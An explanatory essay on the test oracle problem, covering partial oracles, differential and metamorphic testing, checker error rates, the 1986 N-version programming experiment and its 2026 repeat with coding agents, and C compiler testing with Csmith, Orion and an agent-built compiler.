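# The oracle problem for AI outputs in domains without cheap checkers

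## What a test oracle is and what can replace one

A test oracle is any means of deciding whether a given output is correct. The term comes from software testing, where it dates from work by William Howden in 1978. An oracle can be a table of known answers, a formal specification, a second program, or an expert reading a printout. Testers need one because running a program shows only what the program does, not whether it is correct. The oracle problem arises when no oracle exists, or none that is practical to use. The problem now extends well beyond software, because language models produce legal briefs, forecasts and research proposals faster than people can check them.

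### The oracle assumption

Elaine Weyuker gave the classic statement of the problem in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982). Writers on testing usually assumed that the tester, or some outside mechanism, could accurately tell a right output from a wrong one. Weyuker called this the oracle assumption and argued that it often fails. She called a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if using the oracle would take an extraordinary amount of time. In practice, the time condition is usually the one that applies. For example, a person could in principle check a weather simulation by hand, but it would take far too long.

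Weyuker named three classes of such programs. Programs in the first class are written to find an answer that nobody knows. Those in the second produce too much output for anyone to verify all of it. In the third class, the tester has misunderstood the problem and so checks the output against the wrong specification. The tester then confidently passes wrong outputs and rejects right ones, and nothing in the test run reveals the mistake.

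A tester without an oracle can usually still recognize some wrong outputs. Weyuker gives the example of a program that adds up a large corporation's assets. Anyone can see that a total of $300 is wrong without knowing the right total. A total of a million dollars might look fine to the tester, but the company's comptroller, who knows the business, could still reject it. The comptroller could not readily say which of two plausible totals less than a thousand dollars apart was right, so an expert can catch more errors than the tester but not all of them.

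The sine function shows the same thing in numbers. Few people know sin 42° offhand, but many remember that sin 30° is 0.5 and that sin 45° is about 0.7071. Sine rises all the way from 0° to 90°, so sin 42° must lie below 0.7071. The curve also bends downward over that range, which puts it above the straight line joining any two of its points. At 42°, twelve fifteenths of the way from 30° to 45°, the height of that line is

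0.5 + (12/15) × (0.7071 − 0.5) = 0.6657.

Any output outside the range from 0.6657 to 0.7071 is therefore wrong. The true value of sin 42° is 0.6691. A program that read the 42 as radians would return −0.9165 and fail. A program that was off by one degree would fail if it computed sin 41°, which is 0.6561, but pass if it computed sin 43°, which is 0.6820.

A check of this kind is a partial oracle, which can show that some outputs are wrong even when the right answer is unknown. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey of the field, compares real oracles with a hypothetical "ground truth" oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The sine interval is complete because it never rejects the true value, but it is far from sound because it also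 accepts any wrong value inside the interval.

### Four substitutes

A pseudo-oracle is a separately produced program or answer for the same task, which the tester compares with the output. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 in a loop, and a colleague computes the same sum with the formula n(n + 1)/2, which gives 5,050. If the loop stops one step early, it returns 4,950, and the mismatch shows that one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. If both people had thought "up to 100" excluded 100, both would have got 4,950 and the comparison would have passed. This is a common-mode failure, in which two or more separately made versions fail on the same input. The method is most useful if separately written programs fail independently, and only experiments can show whether they do.

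In differential testing, testers run several implementations on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, drew on experience with compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL and described the method as a trade of computer time for human effort. A machine generates millions of tests, and people look only at the few on which the results differ. A difference is not always a bug. If three programs divide −7 by 2 and return a whole number, two may return −3 while the third returns −4, because it rounds down rather than toward zero. All three are right if the specification doesn't fix the direction of rounding. McKeeman warned of such false positives in C, whose standard leaves some choices to the compiler.

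A metamorphic relation is a rule saying how the correct output must change, or stay the same, when the input is changed in a known way. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, noted that testers usually set a passed test aside, although its output could help create the next one. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a large network, where its answer is hard to confirm. If every link runs both ways, the shortest route from y to x must be exactly as long as the one from x to y, so the tester can run the program in both directions and compare. Barr and colleagues use the exponential function, for which e^a × e^−a = 1. A program's answers for 0.3 and −0.3, about 1.3499 and 0.7408, must multiply to 1, and the tester doesn't need to know either value beforehand. But a program that used the wrong base would also pass, since 2^0.3 × 2^−0.3 is 1 too.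 Patel and Hierons (2018), in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, reviewed 137 papers and found that metamorphic testing had drawn more research than any other technique. Researchers have since applied it to language models.

A property check tests something true of every correct output, such as that it falls within a range, that its totals balance, or that reversing the operation recovers the input. Checking that a sine lies between −1 and 1 is one example. Long division is another. If a program reports that 1,000 divided by 7 is 142 with remainder 6, the tester can check that 142 × 7 + 6 equals 1,000. But 141 × 7 + 13 also equals 1,000, so the tester should also check that the remainder is from 0 to 6. Together the two checks are a full oracle, because only the correct answer passes both.

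How well a set of properties replaces an oracle depends on which ones the tester thinks of. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented a tool that tests a property written by the programmer on 100 random inputs. One example is that reversing a list twice must give back the original list, but a program that returns every list unchanged also has this property. Two other laws together define reversal completely: a one-item list stays as it is, and reversing two joined lists gives the second reversed followed by the first reversed. The inputs matter as well. When Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list, 81 of the 100 random cases used a list with at most one item, and a badly broken program could have passed those.

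Barr and colleagues classify oracles by where their information comes from. A specified oracle judges behaviour against a full or partial formal specification. A derived oracle uses other sources, such as documentation, earlier runs or another version of the program. An implicit oracle needs only general knowledge, for instance that a crash is nearly always a fault. When none of these works, a person has to judge, and that person is called the human oracle. Pseudo-oracles and metamorphic relations are derived oracles, and differential testing belongs with them because it also compares versions. Most property checks are specified oracles, since assertions and invariants are parts of a specification, but properties that a tool has inferred from past runs are derived. The boundaries between categories aren't always clear. Barr and colleagues concede that a metamorphic relation is a property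 of the correct function, but they class it as derived because testers usually find such relations by inspecting the program.

That scheme predates large language models, so *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) adds a category for oracles whose only authority is what a model learned in training. Of the 83 studies reviewed, 17 relied mainly on what the model had learned, and 42 reached their verdicts without a specification. The paper's running example is a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. It should return "false" for 1900, which is divisible by 100 but not by 400. A model that writes a test expecting "false" may have used the written rule or guessed, and the test would look the same either way. If someone disputes the verdict, the written rule is the only evidence the tester can cite.

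Many checks also depend on a reference, a stored answer, record or program that the check treats as correct. Some references are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems. The paper surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that score language models, mostly during training.

### What a pass or a flag is worth

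We can measure how well a check works by its detection rate, the share of wrong outputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs it flags. The sine interval check has a false-alarm rate of zero, and its detection rate depends on the kinds of mistakes the program makes.

Take 1,000 outputs of which 20% are wrong, and a check that catches 60% of the wrong ones and flags 10% of the correct ones. Of the 200 wrong outputs it flags 120 and passes 80. Of the 800 correct outputs it flags 80 and passes 720. So 800 outputs pass, and 720 of them are correct: a pass raises the chance that an output is correct from 80% to 90%. Among the 200 flagged outputs 120 are wrong, so a flag is right 60% of the time. In general, if w is the share of outputs that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

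chance that a passed output is correct = (1 − w)(1 − f) / [(1 − w)(1 − f) + w(1 − d)]

chance that a flagged output is wrong = wd / [wd + (1 − w)f].

Both depend heavily on w. Here is the same check, with d at 60% and f at 10%, applied to three batches of outputs:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Share that pass | Chance a pass is correct | Chance a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 69% | 86% |
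| 20% | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| 2% | 89% | 99% | 11% |

When errors are rare, most flags are false alarms. The same effect occurs in medical screening. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that the rarer a disease is, the less sure we can be that a positive result indicates it.

People often report the share of outputs that pass as if it were the share that are correct. In the middle row the two agree, but only by luck, because the check misses exactly as many errors as it raises false alarms. In the top row the pass share overstates accuracy by 15 points, and in the bottom row it understates it by 9. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out the remedy for the case where the check is a language model. People label a sample of outputs, the sample yields estimates of d and f, and the correction is then

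true share correct = (share that pass − (1 − d)) / (d − f).

For the top row this gives (0.65 − 0.40) / 0.50, or 50%, as it should. The correction fails when d equals f, because the check then flags right and wrong outputs equally often and carries no information. Gupta and Joshi find that if a checker's errors are random, the same difference, d − f, determines how fast a model learns from the checker's verdicts, and that the model learns nothing when the difference is zero.

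Measured error rates vary considerably between kinds of checker. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with known answers, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

A check's detection rate also depends on which model produced the outputs. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had the model Qwen2.5-72B judge mathematical solutions by other models. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, whereas a strong model tends to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. If the detection rate in the worked example were 17% instead of 60%, with everything else unchanged, a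 pass would raise the chance of correctness from 80% to only 81%. A rate measured on last year's outputs may therefore overstate how many errors the check will catch in this year's.

The last quantity is the cost ratio, which is the work of checking an output divided by the work of producing it. The ratio can be tiny. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trial division means trying 23 primes, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The computer scientist Manuel Blum, whose work Chen and colleagues build on, included in his definition of a practical checker that it must run faster than the program it checks. Not every substitute meets that standard. A metamorphic test that reruns the program once has a ratio of about 1, and a pseudo-oracle written from scratch can take as much work as the original program, or more.

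False alarms raise the cost of checking, because somebody has to investigate each flag. In the worked example, the check flags a fifth of all outputs. If an automatic check costs 1% of what an output costs to produce, and investigating a flag costs 50%, the average cost ratio is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.11, nearly all of it human time. The ratio also rises when production gets cheaper and checking does not, which is roughly what happens when a model takes a minute to draft something that a lawyer still needs an hour to read.

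### Open-ended outputs

All four substitutes work less well on open-ended AI outputs. A request for a summary or a contract clause has many acceptable answers, so two good versions can differ, and a mismatch between pseudo-oracles or rival implementations is weak evidence of a fault. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a related difficulty by having models write checkers for 222 tasks of the kind given to AI agents. Solving a task takes one valid solution, but a checker must accept every valid solution. The checkers written by GPT-6 Astra, the best of 19 models in the main comparison, rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness,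 so a broken metamorphic relation may only reflect variation between runs. The paper proposes judging over repeated runs, where a strict rule such as a required file format must hold every time and a softer one such as politeness must hold in most, but each repetition raises the cost ratio. Property checks need a specification of what every good summary or contract clause has in common, and usually nobody has written one.

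## One specification, many programs: the missile-launch experiment and its 2026 repeat

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1978 as a way to make software more reliable. Separate programmers or teams write N programs, called versions, from one specification. The system runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. Each version serves as a pseudo-oracle for the others, so experiments on N-version programming also show how far a tester can trust agreement between separately written programs.

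*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes how engineers were already relying on agreement between programs in the 1980s. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Some engineers also argued for testing safety software by running two versions on many inputs and accepting every output on which they agreed. This would avoid working out the right answers by hand, but it could miss common-mode failures.

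### What independence would give

Two programs fail independently if knowing that one has failed on an input doesn't change the chance that the other has. Suppose each fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million, so agreement between them is very strong evidence that the answer is right.

For N versions with failure probabilities p1, p2, …, pN, the chances that none, exactly one, or more than one of them fails on a given input are

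P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − pN)

P1 = P0 × [p1/(1 − p1) + p2/(1 − p2) + … + pN/(1 − pN)]

Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1.

Each term of P1 is the probability that one particular version fails and the others succeed. For three versions that fail on 1%, 2% and 3% of inputs, P0 is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.941094, P1 is 0.057818, and Pmore is 0.001088. If they failed independently, two or more would fail together on about 1,088 of a million inputs.

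The test of independence compares that expected number with the observed one. If n is the number of inputs and K the number on which at least two versions fail, then

z = (K − n × Pmore) / √(n × Pmore × (1 − Pmore))

is the number of standard deviations by which K exceeds its expected value. Under independence, z would be above 2.33 only 1% of the time.

### Twenty-seven programs

Knight taught at the University of Virginia and Leveson at the University of California, Irvine. They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. The specification was for the Launch Interceptor Program, part of an imaginary missile defence system. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and evaluates 15 conditions, such as whether there are three consecutive points too far apart to fit inside a circle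 of a given radius. It then combines the results using a table of rules to determine whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values, the last of which is the launch decision.

The students received 15 worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for every program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared all 241 values with those of a "gold" program, which had undergone several million tests in an earlier project. Any difference or crash counted as a failure.

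The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures were independent, two or more programs would have been expected to fail together on only 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares the experiment with its recent repeat. Knight and Leveson's test of independence gave a z value of 100.51, so they rejected independence.

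Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on 936 inputs in total, so chance alone would have produced about 0.3 shared failures.

### Why programs written apart fail together

Knight and Leveson located 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but the specification required comparisons to six significant digits. The angles 179.98° and 179.99° differ at that precision, while both cosines round to −1.00000. This mistake made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. Another mistake caused more shared failures. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by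 testing whether the angle they form is 0° or 180°, but more than one student forgot the 180° case. As a result, one version failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson later found that apparently unrelated logical errors could also make programs fail on the same inputs, because certain special cases were difficult in several parts of the problem at once.

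A theoretical model published by David Eckhardt and Larry Lee in 1985 explains why keeping programmers apart cannot ensure independence. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Two programs both fail on that input with chance θ², and averaged over all inputs this is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If programs failed independently, the second term on the right would be zero, which happens only when every input is equally difficult. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and the rest never cause a failure. Each program then fails on 0.1% of inputs overall. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on 100 in a million, even though neither programmer copied from the other.

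Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, identifies another cause of joint failures in the Launch Interceptor problem itself. Most of its conditions are true if at least one set of points passes some test. When one set passes, a mistake about another set doesn't change the result, so mistakes show only on inputs where no other set passes, and those inputs are the same for every version. Bishop reports that this masking could raise the rate of joint failures ten- to a hundredfold and calls the problem something of a worst case. Masking could therefore account for much of the tenfold excess in the whole experiment, but hardly for the thousandfold excess between the Virginia program and its Irvine counterpart.

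### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly. They objected that the student programmers had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification gave programs little room to differ. Their own group at UCLA had followed a stricter process in a flight-control project with six versions, and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before acceptance.

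Knight and Leveson answered these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the experiment. The students had tested their own programs, and the 200 test cases only decided which programs were admitted. The average failure rate was 0.0007, well below any that the UCLA group had published, though the UCLA inputs may have been harder. The UCLA flight-control specification ran to 64 pages because it prescribed algorithms, which left less room for diversity. Most importantly, the UCLA group had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. A NASA study of 20 versions, which Kelly had worked on, did test this and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

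Joseph also objected that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the failing versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that when most versions fail, the system has failed anyway, because it cannot deliver the right answer. That is true of a missile interceptor, but the objection matters more to testers, who look for disagreements between programs. Two programs that are wrong in different ways still disagree, so the 1,255 joint failures are an upper limit on the number of inputs for which two or more programs gave the same wrong output.

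The defenders had a better case on quality. A majority vote can only go wrong if most of the versions have faults. If a share p of all versions is flawless, Bishop shows, the chance that a random group of three has a flawless majority is

p²(3 − 2p),

which is 50% when p is 0.5 and 97% when p is 0.9. In a later flight-control experiment with a stricter process and heavier testing, 11 of 12 versions ended up free of known faults. The versions in the NASA study were worse. Half of them had faults, many of them nearly identical, and an average group of three failed only four times less often than a single version.

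### The repeat with coding agents

The 1986 students took about 48 hours on average to write a version, including reading and debugging. Coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs by themselves, can now produce extra versions with little human effort. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used them to repeat the experiment in June 2026. They ran 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in five agent systems and asked each for three versions, one in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. The agents received the 1986 specification word for word, with 15 worked examples.

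Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case admission test. Twelve of the others did not produce the required program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers. The 48 admitted versions then ran on one million inputs, with a new Python program as the reference. Twenty-seven never failed, including all 11 from OpenAI's Codex.

Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected if versions failed independently (z = 29.20). One very poor version makes this excess look milder than the one in 1986. It failed on 10,469 inputs, and its chance coincidences with other versions make up about three quarters of the expected number. Without it, only about 31 joint failures would be expected, and at least 419 remain. Among the 13 Pascal versions alone, Ron and colleagues counted 419 joint failures, compared with 2.70 expected.

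Using different languages and agents did not remove the overlap. The 21 versions that failed at least once form 210 pairs. In 121 of those pairs, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those 121 pairs, the two versions came from different agent systems.

Most of the shared failures occurred in conditions 9 and 14, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions computed the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake reports that they don't.

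Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation is unconvincing for the circle mistake, because the test of whether the points can be "contained within or on a circle" has only one reasonable reading. It is a geometry mistake, like those Knight and Leveson described.

Conditions 3 and 10 concern the angle that three points form. A program can measure this angle in either direction, and the specification's glossary allows both. The two choices are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at six significant digits. Suppose the condition holds if the angle is below π − 3 = 0.141593 radians or, equivalently, if the angle measured in the other direction is above π + 3 = 6.14159. An angle of 0.141591 is below the first limit, so the condition holds. Measured in the other direction, the angle is 6.141594, which rounds to 6.14159. That equals the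 second limit but doesn't exceed it, so the condition fails. The reference program used one direction and versions written with Gemini 3.1 Pro used the other, so the comparison counted some answers as failures even though the specification allowed the method that produced them.

### How much voting helped

Using several versions can reduce failures even when their failures are correlated. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions and counted a failure whenever at least two members failed. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the groups never failed. Knight and Leveson also reported a benefit for the 1986 programs, whose average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one version to 0.00004 for three. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about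 0.000001.

| | 1986 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions run on a million inputs | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures, single version | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Mean failures, group of three | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students' when run alone, but more than three times as often when run in groups of three that voted on the output. The comparison is rough, because the two teams drew their random inputs in different ways. Still, the agents' faults were much more alike, and a majority vote cannot correct a fault that two of the three programs share.

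Much of the drop from 387 to 131 also comes from the one very poor version. It accounts for more than half of the single-version mean (the other 47 versions averaged 173 failures), but in a group of three, two better versions usually outvote it.

Flawless versions explain most of the perfect groups. Of the 11,844 groups that never failed, 10,296 contain at least two versions that never failed. Only the other 1,548 were perfect because their versions' faults did not overlap. The 5,452 groups that did fail averaged 416 failures, and none had more than 419, so nearly all of them failed on the same inputs, the ones that expose the circle mistake. A random group of three had a 68% chance of being perfect, compared with 56% for a single random version, but the groups that failed were about as unreliable as a typical faulty version.

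Littlewood, Popov and Strigini had reached a similar view from theory and earlier experiments in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). They expected diverse versions to improve reliability, but found it hard to establish by how much for any particular system, because that requires measuring how strongly the versions' failures depend on one another.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

The Launch Interceptor Program is a single problem, and perhaps an unusually bad one for voting. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt, and discarded solutions that failed three basic tests. Among pairs of the remaining faulty solutions, 66% failed together significantly more often than by chance. On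 edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, 72% did.

They also measured what share of the possible gain voting achieved. Suppose single programs succeed 80% of the time and voting would raise that to 90% if failures were independent. If voting actually reaches 84%, it has achieved four of the ten possible points, or 0.40. The measured share was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. When all versions came from one model, the figures were only 0.27 and 0.24. Changing the prompt made little difference. In absolute terms, average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

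Programs that fail in different ways may still fail for the same reason. On a problem that required checking whether values on a grid were connected, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same flaw: they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored where the values lay.

No combination did better than the best single model. GPT-OSS-120B alone had a reliability of 0.98, while its strongest pairing, with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Nogueira and colleagues advise developers to test the strongest model before using several versions. But that test needs problems with known answers, which a tester without an oracle may not have. The study left out the largest models of its time. The stronger models in it shared fewer failures with other models, so a mixture of today's best might do better. Repeated solutions by one strong model, however,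 still tended to fail together.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

A tester who uses a second version as a pseudo-oracle can investigate every disagreement rather than follow the majority, and the evidence favours doing so. Bishop describes a project on a nuclear reactor protection system in which any mismatch between three programs led to an analysis of all three. This found 31 of 33 distinct faults. In tests on the Launch Interceptor programs, a fault counted as found only if the majority was right. Comparison revealed 18 of 27 faults, as many as more laborious methods did, but the majority rule missed cases in which two wrong programs outvoted a correct one.

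Comparing versions can reveal an error only when their outputs differ, so it misses any wrong answer they all give. Suppose two versions each fail on 1% of inputs and always give the same wrong answer when both fail. If their failures are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong about 0.01% of the time. If half of each version's failures are shared, it is wrong about 0.5% of the time, so agreement halves the risk of error instead of reducing it a hundredfold. Adding more versions with the same fault doesn't help, just as asking more language models a factual question doesn't help if they have all learned the same error.

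The reference program can have the same problem. If the 2026 reference had contained the circle mistake, versions with that mistake would have passed on conditions 9 and 14, and the correct versions would have appeared to fail. Ron and colleagues guarded against such errors by running 82 separate tests of the reference, which covered the boundary cases they knew of. Knight and Leveson thought it possible, though very unlikely, that their gold program shared a fault with all 27 student programs. Such a fault would not have weakened their case against independence, because it would only have added to the joint failures. It is more serious when a reference is used to decide whether an output is correct, because every comparison passes despite the fault.

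Engineers on the reactor project regarded a set of programs as "perfect" after thorough testing. When they later compared these with another set of corrected programs, they found that the "perfect" programs shared a fault, which came from an incorrect acceptance test.

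## C compilers checked against one another

Testers don't need to write a second version of some kinds of program, because competing versions already exist. C compilers, which translate C source code into instructions a processor can run, are one example. GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, are free, and Intel and other companies have developed commercial ones. They all follow one published standard, which specifies what most programs must output. A computer can write new test programs in seconds and compare the outputs exactly.

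The most serious faults are miscompilations, in which the compiler reports no error but produces a program that does the wrong thing. For example, the version of GCC that shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a five-line function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned 1, meaning "true". Yang, Chen and colleagues found this bug with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011).

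### Generating and comparing programs

A random test is useful only if it reaches the parts of the compiler where faults are likely. McKeeman ranked test programs on seven levels. The lowest consists of random characters, which a compiler nearly always rejects at once, though one compiler crashed on an overlong line. Higher levels add real C words, correct syntax and matching types, and from the fourth level on, some programs compile and run. Many of those were still wasted because they divided by zero, which random programs often do because C's comparison operators return 0 or 1. At the top level, the generator fills in a partly written program that prints its variables before it ends, so wrong values are visible.

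Csmith builds on the same idea. The programs it generates contain functions, loops, arrays and pointers, and need no input. Each program combines the final values of its global variables into a single number, a checksum, and prints it. A script compiles the program with several compilers, runs each compiled version and compares the checksums. If two of three compilers agree, the third is suspect, and a person checks the case. About 10% of the programs apparently never finish, so the script stops them after a time limit.

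### Undefined behaviour

The C standard gives some operations no meaning at all. One is adding 1 to the largest number that a signed variable can hold. If a program does this, the compiler may produce any result, so two correct compilers can disagree. These three lines are an example, on a machine where such variables run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647:

```
int x = 2147483647;
int bigger = (x + 1 > x);
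printf("%d\n", bigger);
```

One compiler may carry out the addition, which wraps round to −2,147,483,648. That is less than x, so the program prints 0. Another may replace the comparison with "true", because x + 1 exceeds x in every case the standard defines, so the program prints 1. Checking the two outputs against each other would flag a bug, although neither compiler has one.

The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose, for example, the order in which to evaluate a function's arguments. Even if few test programs depended on such behaviour, false alarms would far outnumber real bugs. When Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs, LLVM 2.8 miscompiled about two of them. If undefined behaviour had made the compilers disagree on one program in 1,000, it would have caused about 500 false alarms for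 each real miscompilation.

McKeeman removed these cases after compilers disagreed on a test. The system then generated the same program again with a checking function in place of each arithmetic operator, and discarded the test if a check failed. Csmith avoids most of these cases while generating a program. It tracks what each pointer may point to, discards any new code that could be unsafe, and puts arithmetic inside functions that guard against overflow.

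### Reducing the failing program

Csmith found the most bugs with programs of about 81 kilobytes, which are far too long for a developer to debug, so a tester has to shorten them while keeping the failure. McKeeman's system tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as removing a statement or changing a constant to 1, and undid any that made the failure disappear. It typically cut a program of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations.

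Shortening a test program can bring back undefined behaviour. If the reducer deletes the line that gives a variable its first value, the program reads whatever is in memory. The compilers still disagree, but no longer because of the original bug. Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, found that the existing method of deleting stretches of text typically left programs that were too long or invalid in this way, so they built reducers specifically for C. The blog post *Isolating a Free-Range Miscompilation* puts the chance of a false case at "roughly 100%" if the reducer ignores undefined behaviour.

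### What Csmith found

In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler in the study, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and miscompiled others. CompCert's developers had mathematically proved much of it correct, and its wrong-code bugs were outside the proved parts. After the developers had dealt with those bugs, about six processor-years of testing found no more.

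Unlike the missile-launch programs, unrelated compilers never gave the same wrong checksum. Yang and colleagues suggest that most compiler bugs arise during optimization, when each compiler works on its own internal form of the program. The result is good evidence for the parts of C that Csmith covers, but Csmith generates no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion. Comparing checksums also would not have revealed a mistake common to all the compilers.

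### Testing a compiler against itself

A tester with only one compiler can use a metamorphic relation instead. Suppose a program reads a number and prints "even" or "odd" in separate branches. With 4 as the input, the "odd" branch never runs. Deleting the contents of that branch changes what the program does with 5, but its output for 4 must stay the same.

Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014), turned this into a general method. Two programs P and Q are equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if

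P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I.

The tool Orion runs a program on chosen inputs and records which statements never execute. It then makes variants, usually about eight, by randomly deleting some of those statements, compiles each variant and compares its output with the original's. If the original has no undefined behaviour on those inputs, deleting unexecuted code cannot introduce any.

Code that never runs can still affect how a compiler translates a program, because the compiler has to allow for every possible input. One program from GCC's own test suite contained ten checks, each of which would abort the program if a value was wrong. All the values were right, so the abort commands never ran and Orion could delete five of them. That made the function short enough for Clang to copy it into the code that called it, where Clang applied two conflicting optimizations. The first combined the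 reads of three one-byte values into a single four-byte read. The second treated this read as undefined behaviour, because it ran past the end of the data, and left out instructions that the program needed.

In eleven months, Le and colleagues filed 195 reports on GCC and LLVM. Developers confirmed 147 as separate bugs, 79 in GCC and 68 in LLVM, and had fixed 110 by March 2014. Of the confirmed bugs, 95 were miscompilations. Their tool Orion found about as many miscompilations in GCC as Csmith had found over several years, though all except four of the reports started from random programs generated by Csmith.

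Orion's method cannot detect an error that affects the original program and its variants alike. *An Empirical Comparison of Compiler Testing Techniques* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2016) compared it with two alternatives, running each technique for 90 hours on each of two compilers. One alternative compares the output of different compilers, and the other compares one compiler's output with optimization on and off. On the same test programs, comparing different compilers detected the most bugs and Orion's method the fewest. Switching optimization on and off was the fastest and found more of the bugs that optimization causes. It misses a misreading of the C standard that affects every optimization setting, but comparison with a different compiler may reveal such an error.

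### A compiler written by agents

In early 2026, Anthropic had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch in Rust, without internet access. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment.

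At first the agents worked from compiler test suites, where each could take a different failing test. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as the reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. For example, if exactly one of 64 files exposed a fault, compiling half of the remaining candidates with GCC each time would find it in six further builds. Each agent had a different random selection, so the agents could work on different bugs.

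Some files worked separately but failed as a pair. Simple halving can miss these pairs, because the kernel works whenever GCC compiles either file. Carlini needed delta debugging, which tries many subsets of the files, to find them.

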